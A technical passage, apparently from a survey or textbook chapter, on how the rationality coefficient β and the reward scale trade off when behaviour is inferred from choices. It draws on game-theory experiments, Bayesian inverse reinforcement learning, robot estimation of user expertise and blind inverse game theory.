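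Economists have estimated β from games played for money since the 1990s. In these games, the value of a choice depends on what the other player does, and that player is also noisy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that each player follows the exponential rule and correctly expects the other to do so too. In the resulting quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow the exponential rule given the other's. As β grows, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

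In an experiment by Jack Ochs, the row player picks up or down, and the column player picks left or right. The row player wins 4 points for up and left, and 1 point for down and right. Otherwise the column player wins 1 point. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player picks up half the time and the column player picks left 20% of the time. In the experiment, row players picked up 53%, 57% and 61% of the time in the first three blocks of 16 rounds, as if the prize of 4 attracted them. Quantal response equilibrium can explain this, because a noisy player responds to the size of their own payoffs.

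McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs of their experiments into 1982 US cents, so their estimates of β are in units of "per 1982 cent". Bland and Turocy reproduced the estimates for Ochs's game exactly, and *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) lists the original estimates for two other games. Multiplying β by the gap between the best and worst payoffs gives a second way to compare the estimates.

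| Game | β per 1982 cent | Gap between best and worst payoff, in cents | β times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, rounds 1–16 | 1.86 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| Ochs, rounds 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Ochs, rounds 33–48 | 3.31 | 1.11 | 3.7 |
| Ochs, rounds 49–52 | infinite | 1.11 | infinite |
| O'Neill, four options each | about 1.3 | 9.13 | 11.9 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, five options each | about 0.25 | 11.41 | 2.9 |

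With payoffs measured in cents, a β of 1.86 predicts that a person will choose the better option 87% of the time when it is worth one cent more. But in the first 16 rounds of Ochs's game, up was worth only about a quarter of a cent more than down on average, so the same β predicts choices not far from 50-50.

The finite estimates vary about thirteenfold even though they share a unit. Measuring payoffs relative to the gap brings the estimates for Ochs's game and the Rapoport and Boebel game closer together, but the estimate for O'Neill's game remains far from both. None of these estimates seems to describe the rationality of people who play laboratory games in general.

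Part of the variation is sampling error. Turocy simulated 100 experiments on Ochs's game, each with 50 plays by players whose true β was 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17, and half fell outside 1.05 to 1.88.

The infinite estimate for rounds 49–52 has a different cause. Row players went up 45.5% of the time, and column players went left 28.5% of the time. Among all the quantal response equilibria, the Nash equilibrium is the closest to these frequencies, so the best β is infinite. Bland and Turocy also tried a simpler method, which treats the other player's observed frequencies as fixed, turning the game into two ordinary choices. They prove that this method obeys the condition derived above, which matches the players' total payoff to the total the model predicts. Against opponents who went left 28.5% of the time, up was worth 1.14 points and down 0.715, yet row players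 mostly went down. Column players also mostly chose their worse option, so the simpler method gives β = 0.

So the same four rounds can make the players look either perfectly rational or completely random, depending on what the observer assumes they expected. Knowing the payoffs doesn't settle this. The two methods usually disagree less than this. For one game from an experiment by Selten and Chmura, they give 1.23 and 1.07 per payoff point, and *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that 1.05 is the single value that best fits all of that experiment's games.

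### Money as a unit of reward

A payoff in cents is a known reward only if each extra cent is worth the same to the player. Most people value each extra cent less as they get more money, so payoffs in cents may not fix the reward scale.

Suppose a person picks 2 euros over 1 euro 80% of the time. If reward equals euros, β is 1.39. If reward is the square root of the amount, the difference in reward is 0.414, so β is 3.35. For a choice between 5 euros and 4 euros, the first reward function again predicts that the person picks the larger amount 80% of the time, while the second predicts 69%. Offering several amounts can therefore reveal the shape of the reward function, but not its scale.

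Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found a game in which the curvature of utility clearly matters. Each player chooses between a safe option that pays 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that pays 370 or 10 cents. They prove that if players value every cent equally, the column player picks the risky option at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium, whatever β is. Column players in the experiment picked it 35% of the time. Noise alone can't explain that, which is good evidence that money isn't the right unit of reward.

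They therefore let the utility of x cents be x to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ measures risk aversion and ρ = 0 means that every cent counts equally. They noticed that raising ρ also shrinks all the utilities, which has the same effect as lowering β. To separate the two, they rescaled the utilities so that the worst outcome, 10 cents, has utility 0 and the best, 370 cents, has utility 1. Their β is then the log-odds of choosing the best outcome over the worst. Although the experiment paid real money, the utility scale still came from a normalisation.

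Across three sets of experiments, the estimates of the risk-aversion parameter ρ were 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43. The temperatures were 0.010, 0.150 and 0.042, which correspond to β of 100, 7 and 24. Risk aversion seems to be a stable feature of the players, but β does not. Goeree and colleagues suspect that the differences in β come from payoff scales, subject pools and procedures. Ochs, for example, paid in lottery tickets for a cash prize, so his payoffs are hard to put on the same scale as the others.

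It helps to measure the curvature separately. The people who played the safe-or-risky game also made ten choices between lotteries with the same four payoffs. Someone who valued every cent equally would have taken the safe lottery four times, but the most common number was six. The ρ of 0.31 and the β estimated from these choices predict behaviour in the game quite well. On Ochs's data, however, a model in which people misjudge probabilities fits almost as well as one with curvature. The misjudgement model raises the estimated β from about 1.5 to 2.1 per point, but it requires people to underweight small probabilities, and other experiments usually find the reverse.

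A money anchor has another weakness when the observer compares people. If one commuter has a β of 0.20 per euro and another has 0.40, the second might choose more carefully or might need the euro more. Precise prices in euros don't help distinguish these explanations, because the observer doesn't know what a euro is worth to each commuter.

### Whether β stays constant

An anchored β is useful only if it applies beyond the choices used to estimate it. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 80% of the time, and the observer then multiplies both rewards by four. If β stays the same, the product of β and the reward difference also quadruples, and the person picks the better option 99.6% of the time. If β falls to a quarter of its value, they still pick it 80% of the time. The observer can distinguish these two cases without knowing the original reward scale, as long as the rewards were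 actually multiplied by four.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, ran this test with games similar to Ochs's. In their game A, the row player wins 90 cents when the outcome is up and left, and every other prize is 10 cents. Game B multiplies the column player's payoffs by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. The Nash equilibrium is the same in all three games. But if β is constant in units of 1/cent, the quantal response equilibrium should change a lot. With β = 0.2, for example, the share of row players choosing up should fall from 86% in game A to 63% in game C, and the share of column players choosing left should fall from 19% to 11%.

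The actual shares hardly changed between games. Row players chose up about 64%, 63% and 59% of the time in games A, B and C, and column players chose left about 23%, 25% and 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that the data gave little support to the predicted effect of payoff size. They got a significantly better fit by letting β differ between players.

Goeree and colleagues offer a curved utility function as an alternative. With ρ = 0.43, quadrupling a payoff multiplies its utility by only 2.2. With β held constant, their model predicts almost no change between games B and C, as observed. Whether β is constant depends on how utility is normalised. If they had set the best outcome to 1 separately in each game, the same fit would show β rising 2.2-fold when the payoffs quadrupled.

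Much larger stakes do seem to change behaviour. In a centipede game, two players alternately choose whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass it on. Perfectly rational players who expect each other to be rational take immediately, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, report that fewer than 10% of people do so in ordinary experiments. When the potential payoffs ran to thousands of dollars, people took more often, though still far from always. We would expect this if β falls more slowly than the stakes rise, or if utility flattens out but keeps growing, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

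The curvature can also change with stakes. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people choosing between lotteries became more risk-averse as payoffs grew 20, 50 and 90 times larger. A power curve fitted to one range of payoffs is therefore unreliable far outside that range.

Practice and the type of task also affect β. Ochs's players had the same payoffs throughout, yet their estimated β roughly doubled between rounds 17–32 and 33–48. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, people compared two routes almost perfectly but steered much less well with a slippery control. An observer who calibrates β on easy comparisons will therefore trust demonstrations too much. The safest calibration uses the same kind of task as the demonstrations, at similar stakes, with people who have had similar practice.

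### When the model's equations fix the scale

An observer can sometimes estimate β without an anchor or prior because β and r don't cancel in the model. This usually means that someone has accidentally put a unit into the equations.

Written with its entropy bonus in view, the soft value of the maximum-causal-entropy model is

V(s) = E[Q(s, a)] + H(s)/β,

where H is the entropy. The formula for demonstrations in Ghosal and colleagues differs slightly. The person chooses with probability proportional to exp(βQ), but plans with V(s) = E[Q(s, a)] + H(s), so the weight on entropy is 1 whatever β is. The two models agree when β = 1 and disagree otherwise.

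In the two-step example, with the original rewards and β = 1, the person goes right with probability 0.755. If the rewards are halved and β is doubled, the person still picks the better action in s1 88% of the time, which earns 0.881 on average. Adding the entropy of that choice, 0.365, gives s1 a value of 1.246. Subtracting the 0.5 for L and multiplying by β = 2 gives log-odds of 1.492, so the probability of going right rises to 0.82. This change in behaviour makes it possible to tell the two combinations of reward scale and β apart.

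This happens because of the entropy term, which in this model makes a fair coin flip in the future worth exactly log 2, or about 0.69, units of reward. Reward has no unit of its own, so the entropy term's weight of 1 sets one. If the observer instead treats the weight as an unknown number w, then (r, β, w) and (kr, β/k, kw) produce the same behaviour, and the scale is as ambiguous as before.

The resulting estimate depends only on how much the person seems to value future randomness, so it is the same for careful and careless people. Suppose the observer knows that the prize in s1 is worth twice as much as L, but doesn't know the scale. The choices in s1 give a scaled prize of 2, so L has a scaled reward of 1. Under the mixed model, the log-odds of going right are then 0.762 + 0.365β, which the observer can solve for β. If the person follows the consistent maximum-causal-entropy model, the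 log-odds are 1.127 and the estimate is β = 1, whether their true β is 0.1 or 50. This happens because the mixed model with coefficient 1 and the person's scaled rewards reproduces their choices exactly. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with the same scaled rewards, the log-odds are 1 and the estimate is always 0.65.

Ghosal and colleagues find β by calibrating against a known reward. Someone who fitted the same equations to demonstrations with an unknown reward could get a precise but meaningless estimate of β.

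Rawat and Rust show where the consistent weight comes from when the noise is a set of hidden payoffs with spread τ. These payoffs produce the apparent mistakes and also raise the value the person expects from the next choice, so the same τ appears in both planning and choice. Decisions might be noisier in some places than in others, and Tran and colleagues describe route-choice models that give each road link its own scale. The ratios between these scales are meaningful, but multiplying all the scales and the rewards by the same factor still leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

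An observer can check any model by doubling every reward, halving β and seeing whether the likelihood changes. If it does, and there is no anchor or prior, the equations alone fix the scale, and the observer should ask whether they have any reason to believe the part that fixes it.

An anchored estimate also depends on the functional form, though less severely, because going from an 80/20 split to β = log 4 assumes the exponential rule. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without further restrictions on the noise, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues explain how in their 2018 review. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 2, and a person misjudges the worse one's value by +2 a fifth of the time and by −0.5 otherwise. The errors average to zero, and the person picks the worse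 option 20% of the time, just like someone with β = log 4. But if the gap between the options grew to 3, this person would never make a mistake, while the exponential rule predicts about one mistake in every 65 choices.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reply that the standard assumption, that errors are independent and identically distributed across options, rules out such cases and leaves a model that experiments can refute. They are right, but the exponential shape may still be wrong. An observer who knows the rewards can test it by asking questions with different reward gaps and checking that the log-odds grow in proportion to the gap.

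## Estimating reward and rationality together from one source

An observer often has only a record of behaviour, with no prize money to calibrate against. Several groups of researchers have built methods that estimate both a reward and a rationality coefficient from such a record. The choices determine only the product βr, so the split between β and r must come from something the researchers supplied, and it is often hard to find out what that was.

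### Sampling with a prior on β

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) extends the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir, who treated β as fixed. It keeps the Boltzmann-rational model but gives β a Gamma(1, 1) prior. This prior has density exp(−β), so its mean is 1 and only about 5% of its probability lies above 3. The reward of each state has a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

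No simple formula gives the resulting posterior, so a computer draws samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. Draw a reward function and a value of β at random from their priors.
2. Work out Q* for that reward, then use Q* and β to find the likelihood of the pair.
3. Move to the new pair if its likelihood is higher than the current pair's. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
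4. Go back to step 1.

Over a long run, the computer spends time at each pair in proportion to that pair's posterior probability. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that 10,000 samples were enough, with the first 2,000 steps thrown away.

A small example shows what the priors do. Suppose unlimited data show that a person picks A over B exactly 80% of the time, so that β times the reward difference d is log 4, or 1.39. Let β have the exponential prior above, and let d have a uniform prior between 0 and 1. For each d, exactly one β fits the data, namely (log 4)/d. The posterior density of d is therefore proportional to

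(1/d) · exp(−(log 4)/d).

The exponential is the prior density at the β that corresponds to d. The factor 1/d comes from the change of variables, because a narrow band of βd corresponds to a band of β whose width is proportional to 1/d.

This distribution has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.38 and 0.98. The matching values of β run from 3.63 down to 1.42. More data can't narrow these ranges, because the calculation already assumes infinitely many choices. The same sums for other choice frequencies give:

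| A chosen over B | βd | Posterior mean of d | Standard deviation of d | Posterior mean of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 2.11 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 5.46 |

When a person picks A more often, the observer's estimates of both the reward difference and β rise, whichever one is responsible. If the true difference were 0.2 and the true β were 6.93, the person would also pick A 80% of the time. The observer would then assign a probability of only 0.1% to a difference of 0.2 or less, and more of the same data would not correct this.

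The answer also depends on the details of the priors. If the two rewards are each uniform between 0 and 1, as in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's model, small differences are more likely beforehand and the mean of d falls from 0.72 to 0.60. If d can instead go up to 10, its mean rises to 4.29. Taken literally, the printed pseudocode cancels the prior on β, because it mistakenly divides the likelihood by the prior density before comparing pairs, a step that isn't in the text's derivation. In the example, the density of d would then be proportional to 1/d, which has infinite area near zero, so there would be no posterior.

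*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves that the posterior in partially identified problems approaches a limit in which the data determine only a region and the prior determines how probability is distributed within it. Here the region is the curve βd = log 4. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) explains that, conditional on the identified quantity, further data do not revise the prior on the rest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, describes this result with the phrase "there is no Bayesian free lunch".

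The problem is easy to miss in practice because the posterior of d differs from its prior. The mean rose from 0.5 to 0.72 because the observer learned about βd, and the priors converted that into a shift in d. Comparing prior and posterior would not reveal this, but collecting four times as much data would, since the spread of an identifiable quantity should then roughly halve.

The observer could also report the whole curve without judging where on it the person sits. For a broad class of discrete choice models, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a posterior over the set of compatible parameters concentrates on the true set as the sample grows. Applied here, this approach would estimate the curve more precisely with more data, without favoring any point on it.

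### Rewards that add up to one

In a follow-up, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) switch to a Dirichlet prior on the reward, which makes the rewards of all the states add up to 1. They write that this has the advantage of "clearly separating the reward function" from the coefficient.

It doesn't quite do so. In the choice between A and B, rewards of 1 and 0 with β = 1.39 add up to 1, and so do rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 with β = 2.77. Both pairs predict an 80/20 split. The loophole is that adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so an observer can shrink all the differences and then add back whatever the total has lost. For n states and any t between 0 and 1, the reward

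t · r(s) + (1 − t)/n

adds up to 1 if r does, and with coefficient β/t it predicts the same behaviour as r with β. This holds for any discounted task that never ends, where a constant raises the value of every action equally.

With two options and a flat Dirichlet prior, the reward difference is uniform between 0 and 1. If the prior on β is exponential, the posterior is the one in the table, and it never narrows. A convention that can't be undone by adding a constant to every reward would work better. For example, setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 gives β = 1.39 in the two-option case, although the observer still chose the units of β.

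### What the sampler's experiments measure

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their sampler on two kinds of simulated task. In one, each of four actions led to a random quarter of the states. The other was a maze in which a move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. The demonstrators followed the Boltzmann-rational rule. For each method, the researchers computed the policy that maximises the inferred reward and measured how much less of the demonstrator's true reward it earned than the best possible policy. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

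The sampler's policy lost less than the demonstrator's own behaviour, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal, and it improved as the demonstrations got longer. It makes sense that the policy could beat the demonstrator, because a method that attributes some actions to noise can leave the demonstrator's mistakes out of its policy. A variant that also reconstructed the sequence of rewards the demonstrator had received beat the demonstrator less consistently. Three older methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, did not improve on the demonstrator on average.

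These results give little information about β. The policy that maximises r also maximises 2r, so a wrong split between β and the reward scale doesn't affect performance on this measure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of estimating β, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attribute the weak result of the Ramachandran and Amir method to its restrictive prior.

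Later Bayesian work often goes back to a fixed coefficient. The sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats β as given. It proposes Q-values first and derives the reward from them, which avoids solving the planning problem for every candidate. On a grid with 144 squares, it needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample, against 246 seconds for the older method. The same approach should work with an unknown β, since β only affects how Q-values translate into choice probabilities. Sampling would be faster, but the posterior would still have its long ridge of equally good combinations of reward and β.

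### A belief over weights and temperatures

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, want a robot to learn both what its user wants and how skilled the user is. A robot that identifies its user as a novice can offer more help and be more careful about copying the demonstrations. The paper uses the maximum-causal-entropy model and measures expertise by the temperature τ = 1/β, which is low for an expert.

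Their simulated people steer a robot to a goal across a grid with obstacles, one-way roads, slow zones, busy zones and areas to avoid. The reward is a weighted sum of five features, such as path length and whether the robot is in an area to avoid. The weights θ represent the person's preferences.

In the simpler of their two approaches, the robot has a finite list of hypotheses, each a pair of a weight vector and a temperature. It starts with equal probability on every pair. After each trip, it multiplies each pair's probability by the likelihood of that trip under that pair, then rescales so the total is 1. The temperatures are 0.01, 0.09, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, which correspond to β from 100 down to 0.1.

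Each weight can be 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues count 3,124 weight vectors, which is 5⁵ − 1, the number of all combinations except the one with only zeros. They describe the weights in each vector as adding up to 1, but most of these combinations do not add up to 1. Rescaling every vector to add up to 1 and merging duplicates would leave 3,031, because vectors whose nonzero weights are all equal appear in four sizes each. The researchers merged duplicates in a later experiment, reducing 26 vectors to 19.

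So the large list contains either vectors of different lengths or duplicates. Duplicates would do little harm beyond giving some preferences extra prior probability. Different lengths would make some hypotheses indistinguishable. For example, a weight of 1 on path length alone with τ = 10 predicts the same behaviour as a weight of 0.5 with τ = 5. There would be 62 such pairs among the 18,744 combinations of weights and temperature.

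These pairs would rarely matter, because each main experiment used only 5 to 20 weight vectors drawn at random from the full list. Even with 20 vectors, only about one sample in 800 would contain an indistinguishable pair. Nearly every direction in the sample appeared at only one length, which fixed the scale. The robot could tell τ = 5 from τ = 10 because its list contained no rescaled version of the same preferences.

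### Results on simulated people

The main experiment had 300 instances, one for each combination of five environments, five runs, four list sizes and three levels of expertise. In each instance the robot watched 20 trips. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared joint estimation with two alternatives. One assumed the wrong preferences and estimated only the expertise. The other assumed the wrong level of expertise, such as low for an expert, and estimated only the preferences.

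Assuming the wrong preferences gave worse estimates of τ, mostly for people of high and medium expertise. Assuming the wrong expertise did much more damage, producing a "regret" about 100 times that of joint estimation.

Regret usually means the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues instead compute the average absolute difference between the soft values of states under the true and estimated weights, using the true τ for both. This measure depends on the scale of the weights, so an estimate with exactly the right proportions but half the right scale would score poorly, even though a robot that maximised it would lose no true reward.

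The wrong expertise level also did more damage because the robot couldn't rescale the weights. Suppose a person has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two features and τ = 1. Option A is one unit better on the first feature, and option B is one unit better on the second. The reward difference is 0.6, so the person picks A 65% of the time. A robot that assumes τ = 0.1 needs a reward difference of only 0.06 to explain this. If the weights must add up to 1, it concludes that they are 0.53 and 0.47, and that the person is almost indifferent between the features. Weights of 0.08 and 0.02 would also fit and would keep the four-to-one ratio, but the constraint rules them out. The hundredfold difference therefore applies to a robot that fixes both the temperature and the length of the weights.

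For people of low expertise, 20 trips were too few to tell τ = 5 from τ = 10. The estimates improved when Carreno-Medrano and colleagues ran 100 more instances with 40 trips each. This suggests that the problem was too little data, since more trips would not help to separate two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. In the other cases, the robot usually identified the right expertise group within 5 trips and the preferences after about 15.

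The tests above always included the true weights and temperature in the robot's list, which no real user can guarantee. When Carreno-Medrano and colleagues drew the true values from outside a list of 20 vectors, the average error in τ tripled and their regret measure increased about sixfold. The estimated weights also pointed further from the true ones. In one environment, they tried lists of up to 100 vectors. Longer lists helped a little when the true values were missing. When the true values were present, longer lists made the regret slightly worse, because they contained more wrong candidates that predicted the same trips.

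### The continuous search

To avoid depending on a list of candidate values, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also used a sampler similar to Ramachandran and Amir's, which could draw any weights between 0 and 1 and any temperature τ between 0.01 and 10. They gave the weights a uniform prior and τ a normal prior with mean 5.005 and standard deviation 1.5.

Here the priors have to fix the scale, and they push it upwards. Suppose the person's true temperature τ is 1 and their largest weight is 0.5. The temperature and all the weights can then double without changing the behaviour before any weight reaches its limit of 1. The normal prior favours a temperature near 5. The uniform prior on five weights also favours long vectors, because a five-dimensional box has much more volume far from the origin than close to it. With unlimited data, the posterior density of τ is therefore proportional to τ⁵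 times the normal prior for τ up to 2. Its mean is 1.79, so the robot would overestimate both the temperature and the weights by 79% if no tighter limit on the weights applied.

The researchers drew the true temperatures uniformly between 0.01 and 5, so about 40% of them were below 2, a range with a prior probability of about 2%. Even so, the search did better than the list, whose error in τ after 40 trips was about 1.5 times as large and whose regret was about 2.5 times as large. The two methods recovered the direction of the weights almost equally well, with a cosine similarity to the true weights of 0.90 for the search and 0.88 for the list. The comparison somewhat favored the search, because the true weights were never among the 20 vectors in the list. The list was about four times faster.

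### Six drivers in a simulated warehouse

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied the list method to recordings of real people. Eight users each marked roads and forbidden zones on the plan of a simulated warehouse and then drove a robot across it. Six recordings were usable, each of one trip by a different person. The list had 19 weight vectors, each summing to 1, and five temperatures between 0.1 and 10. The last column of the table gives the route length for a near-perfect driver with the inferred weights.

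| User | Estimated τ | Weights on short path, forbidden zones, roads | Length driven | Length with inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 148 | 122 |
| 02 | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 130 | 120 |
| 06 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 162 | 112 |
| 07 | 0.87 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 | 132 | 118 |
| 05 | 0.99 | 0.66, 0, 0.34 | 168 | 132 |
| 08 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 176 | 110 |

The users fall into two groups whose temperatures differ about threefold. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues remark that only the relative size of τ matters here. The grouping would hold if the weights had unit length instead of adding up to 1, because the ratio between two users' temperatures could change by a factor of at most √3 (1.73). The order within a group is less secure, since users 02 and 06 have the same τ in the table but would have 0.50 and 0.42 with unit-length weights.

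Nobody knows these users' true weights, so the estimates can't be checked. User 08 drove the longest route, yet the method gives that user one of the highest weights on a short path and attributes the mismatch to low expertise. That may be right, but the method would give the same result if the user wanted something that the three features leave out, such as a wide margin around the shelves. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen features could spoil the estimate of expertise.

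User 07 drove almost as short a route as user 02 and broke the road rules equally often, but user 07's estimated temperature was almost three times as high. The posterior had two peaks, one for a skilled user who didn't care about roads and one for an unskilled user who didn't care about forbidden zones. The reported estimate of 0.87 averages over both peaks, so it may not describe either kind of user.

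*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, because a person may attend to some features and neglect others. If each coefficient multiplies the weight of its feature, the choices determine only the products, so even the relative sizes of the weights are ambiguous. The method assumes a high coefficient for the features that the robot has just asked the person to attend to, and a low one for the rest. It tunes these two values on held-out data with simulated human feedback, so their accuracy depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

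### Two opponents instead of one person

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study two-player zero-sum games in which the observer sees only the players' moves. They assume that both players have the same temperature and are in a quantal response equilibrium. An earlier method, in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), recovers the payoffs when the observer already knows the temperature. Virk and colleagues do not assume that the temperature is known.

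The payoff Q(a, b) for row action a and column action b is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ. Write μ(a) and ν(b) for the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions. Taking the log-odds of each row action against action 1 gives

Σ ν(b)[Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = τ log [μ(a)/μ(1)],

and the column player's choices give matching equations with the signs of the payoffs reversed. The observer can estimate every probability in these equations by counting, so they are linear in θ and τ. Stacking them gives Xθ = τy, where X contains the features averaged over the opponent's play and y contains the log-odds. Any solution (θ, τ) can be multiplied by a positive k, so the scale is as ambiguous in games as it is for a single person.

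The observer counts how often each action occurs, builds X and y from the counts, and finds the vector w that fits Xw = y with the smallest squared error. This w estimates the scaled reward θ/τ. The observer then assumes that θ has a known length C and sets τ = C/‖w‖ and θ = τw.

Take a game with two actions each. The column player pays the row player θ₁ for up and left, θ₂ for down and right, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the row player goes up 51.07% of the time and the column player goes left 26.06% of the time. The log-odds are 0.043 and −1.043, and the equations are

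0.2606w₁ − 0.7394w₂ = 0.043

−0.5107w₁ + 0.4893w₂ = −1.043.

The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. From the players' behaviour, the observer can infer only that one prize is three times the other. If the observer assumes that θ has length 1, the estimated prizes are 0.949 and 0.316, and the estimated τ is 0.316. If the real prizes are 3 euros and 1 euro, the true τ is 1 euro, and the observer has underestimated both prizes and τ by a factor of 3.16.

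### When the length is enough

Virk and colleagues prove that, given the length of θ, the observer can determine θ and τ uniquely from the equilibrium if and only if the matrix X has full column rank and the equilibrium is not uniform, so that y isn't zero. Full column rank means that no nonzero combination of the features leaves all the equations unchanged. The requirement that the equilibrium not be uniform is redundant, because if X has full column rank and θ has positive length, then Xθ can't be zero, and neither can y.

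Matching pennies with equal prizes on the two matching outcomes fails the test, because players choose each action half the time, however large the prizes and however rational the players. In the example above, this is the case θ₁ = θ₂, which makes the two equations identical.

The rank condition also rules out the problem that undermined the rule that rewards add up to 1. Suppose the row player pays a fixed fee each round, and the fee is a third unknown. A constant doesn't affect the players' choices, so the fee's column in X contains only zeros, and the condition fails. Knowing the length of θ then doesn't determine the temperature, because the fee can account for any share of that length. If the length is 1, τ is 0.316 when the fee is zero and 0.105 when the fee is nine times the smaller prize.

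Most games have far more payoffs than equations. A game with ten actions for each player has 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the method works only if a few features describe the payoffs. When the rank condition fails, Virk and colleagues construct a confidence set. It contains every pair (θ, τ) that comes close enough to satisfying the estimated equations, with θ fixed at the assumed length. Given an upper limit on τ and enough data, this set contains all the compatible pairs with any probability the observer chooses. Of the three methods, only this one reports ambiguity in the estimates, though only the part that remains after fixing the length of θ.

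### How fast the estimates improve

With N observed plays, the errors in θ and τ shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving them takes four times as many plays. The proof requires every action to have probability at least ξ > 0. The error bound gets worse as ξ shrinks, because y contains logarithms of action probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare actions. If an action never occurs in the data, its estimated log-odds are infinite. The method therefore has difficulty with highly rational players, who tend to avoid bad actions.

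Virk and colleagues checked the rate on random games with ten actions for each player, five features and a true τ of 2, averaging over 50 trials. On a logarithmic scale the errors fell with slopes of −0.49 for θ and −0.48 for τ, close to the predicted −0.5. They then compared their estimator with the earlier kind of method, which needs a value for τ, using 10,000 plays:

| Method | Assumed τ | Error in θ |
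|---|---|---|
| Blind estimator, length of θ known | none | 0.124 |
| Earlier method, correct τ | 2 | 0.140 |
| Earlier method, τ too low | 1 | 0.503 |
| Earlier method, τ too high | 4 | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues present this as evidence that an observer needs to estimate τ. The errors in the last two rows are almost exactly what rescaling alone would produce. The true weights have length 1, so assuming half the true τ would halve the estimated weights and give an error of 0.5, and assuming double the true τ would double them and give an error of 1. The direction of θ is just as good in all three rows of the earlier method.

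The blind estimator does well because the researchers gave it the true length of θ. It slightly outperforms the method with the correct τ, probably because fixing the length removes one source of random error. An observer who assumed a length of 2 would do about as badly as one who assumed that τ was 4. The estimator is therefore useful only to an observer who knows the size of the payoffs and can use it in place of the temperature.

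Virk and colleagues show that if the assumed length of θ is too large by some factor, the estimated τ is too large by the same factor, while the estimated direction of θ is unaffected. In a test with a true length of 5 and a true τ of 2, they varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated τ changed in proportion, and the error in direction stayed low.

They also left one of the five features out of the estimation. The error in direction, measured against the best four-feature approximation, still fell as the data grew, and so did the error in predicted behaviour. However, if the missing weight isn't zero, the vector of the four remaining weights is shorter than 1, so an observer who forces it to have length 1 would tend to overestimate the temperature τ. With five equal weights and unrelated features, the overestimate would be about 12%.

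### Games with several rounds

The same approach works for Markov games, in which the players' actions also affect the next state. Virk and colleagues assume that the total future payoff Q in each state is a weighted sum of known features, with the same θ and τ in every state. The observer stacks the equations from all the states, solves for θ/τ, and separates θ from τ by assuming a length for θ, as before. The observer then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q to get the reward for a single round.

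Only the assumption about features rules out potential shaping, the other ambiguity in sequences of choices. Shaping changes Q by an amount that depends only on the state, and the rank condition requires that no combination of features can produce such a change. If the features can't represent the true payoffs, the observer still gets a unique answer, but it may be wrong.

The errors in θ, τ and the rewards again shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, provided the players visit every state often enough. The proof assumes that the observer knows the game's transition probabilities. In simulations with eight states and five actions per player, estimating these probabilities from the data made almost no difference, with slopes of −0.48 against −0.50. The simulations drew the same number of plays in every state, whereas recordings of real players would usually cover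 the states less evenly.

In either kind of game, if the rank condition holds, one prize known in money can replace the assumed length. The observer runs the method with any length, then multiplies every payoff and the temperature by the ratio of the known prize to its estimate.

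## Several demonstrators with different rationality levels

If two people have the same reward function, their choices can identify the ratio of their rationality coefficients, β₁ and β₂, but not the absolute value of either. Suppose both choose many times between A and B, and A is worth d more than B to each of them. If the first picks A 80% of the time and the second 60%, their log-odds are β₁d = 1.386 and β₂d = 0.405. Dividing one by the other cancels d, so β₁ must be about 3.4 times β₂. But d is unknown, so the coefficients could be 1.386 and 0.405 with d = 1, or 13.86 and 4.05 with d = 0.1.

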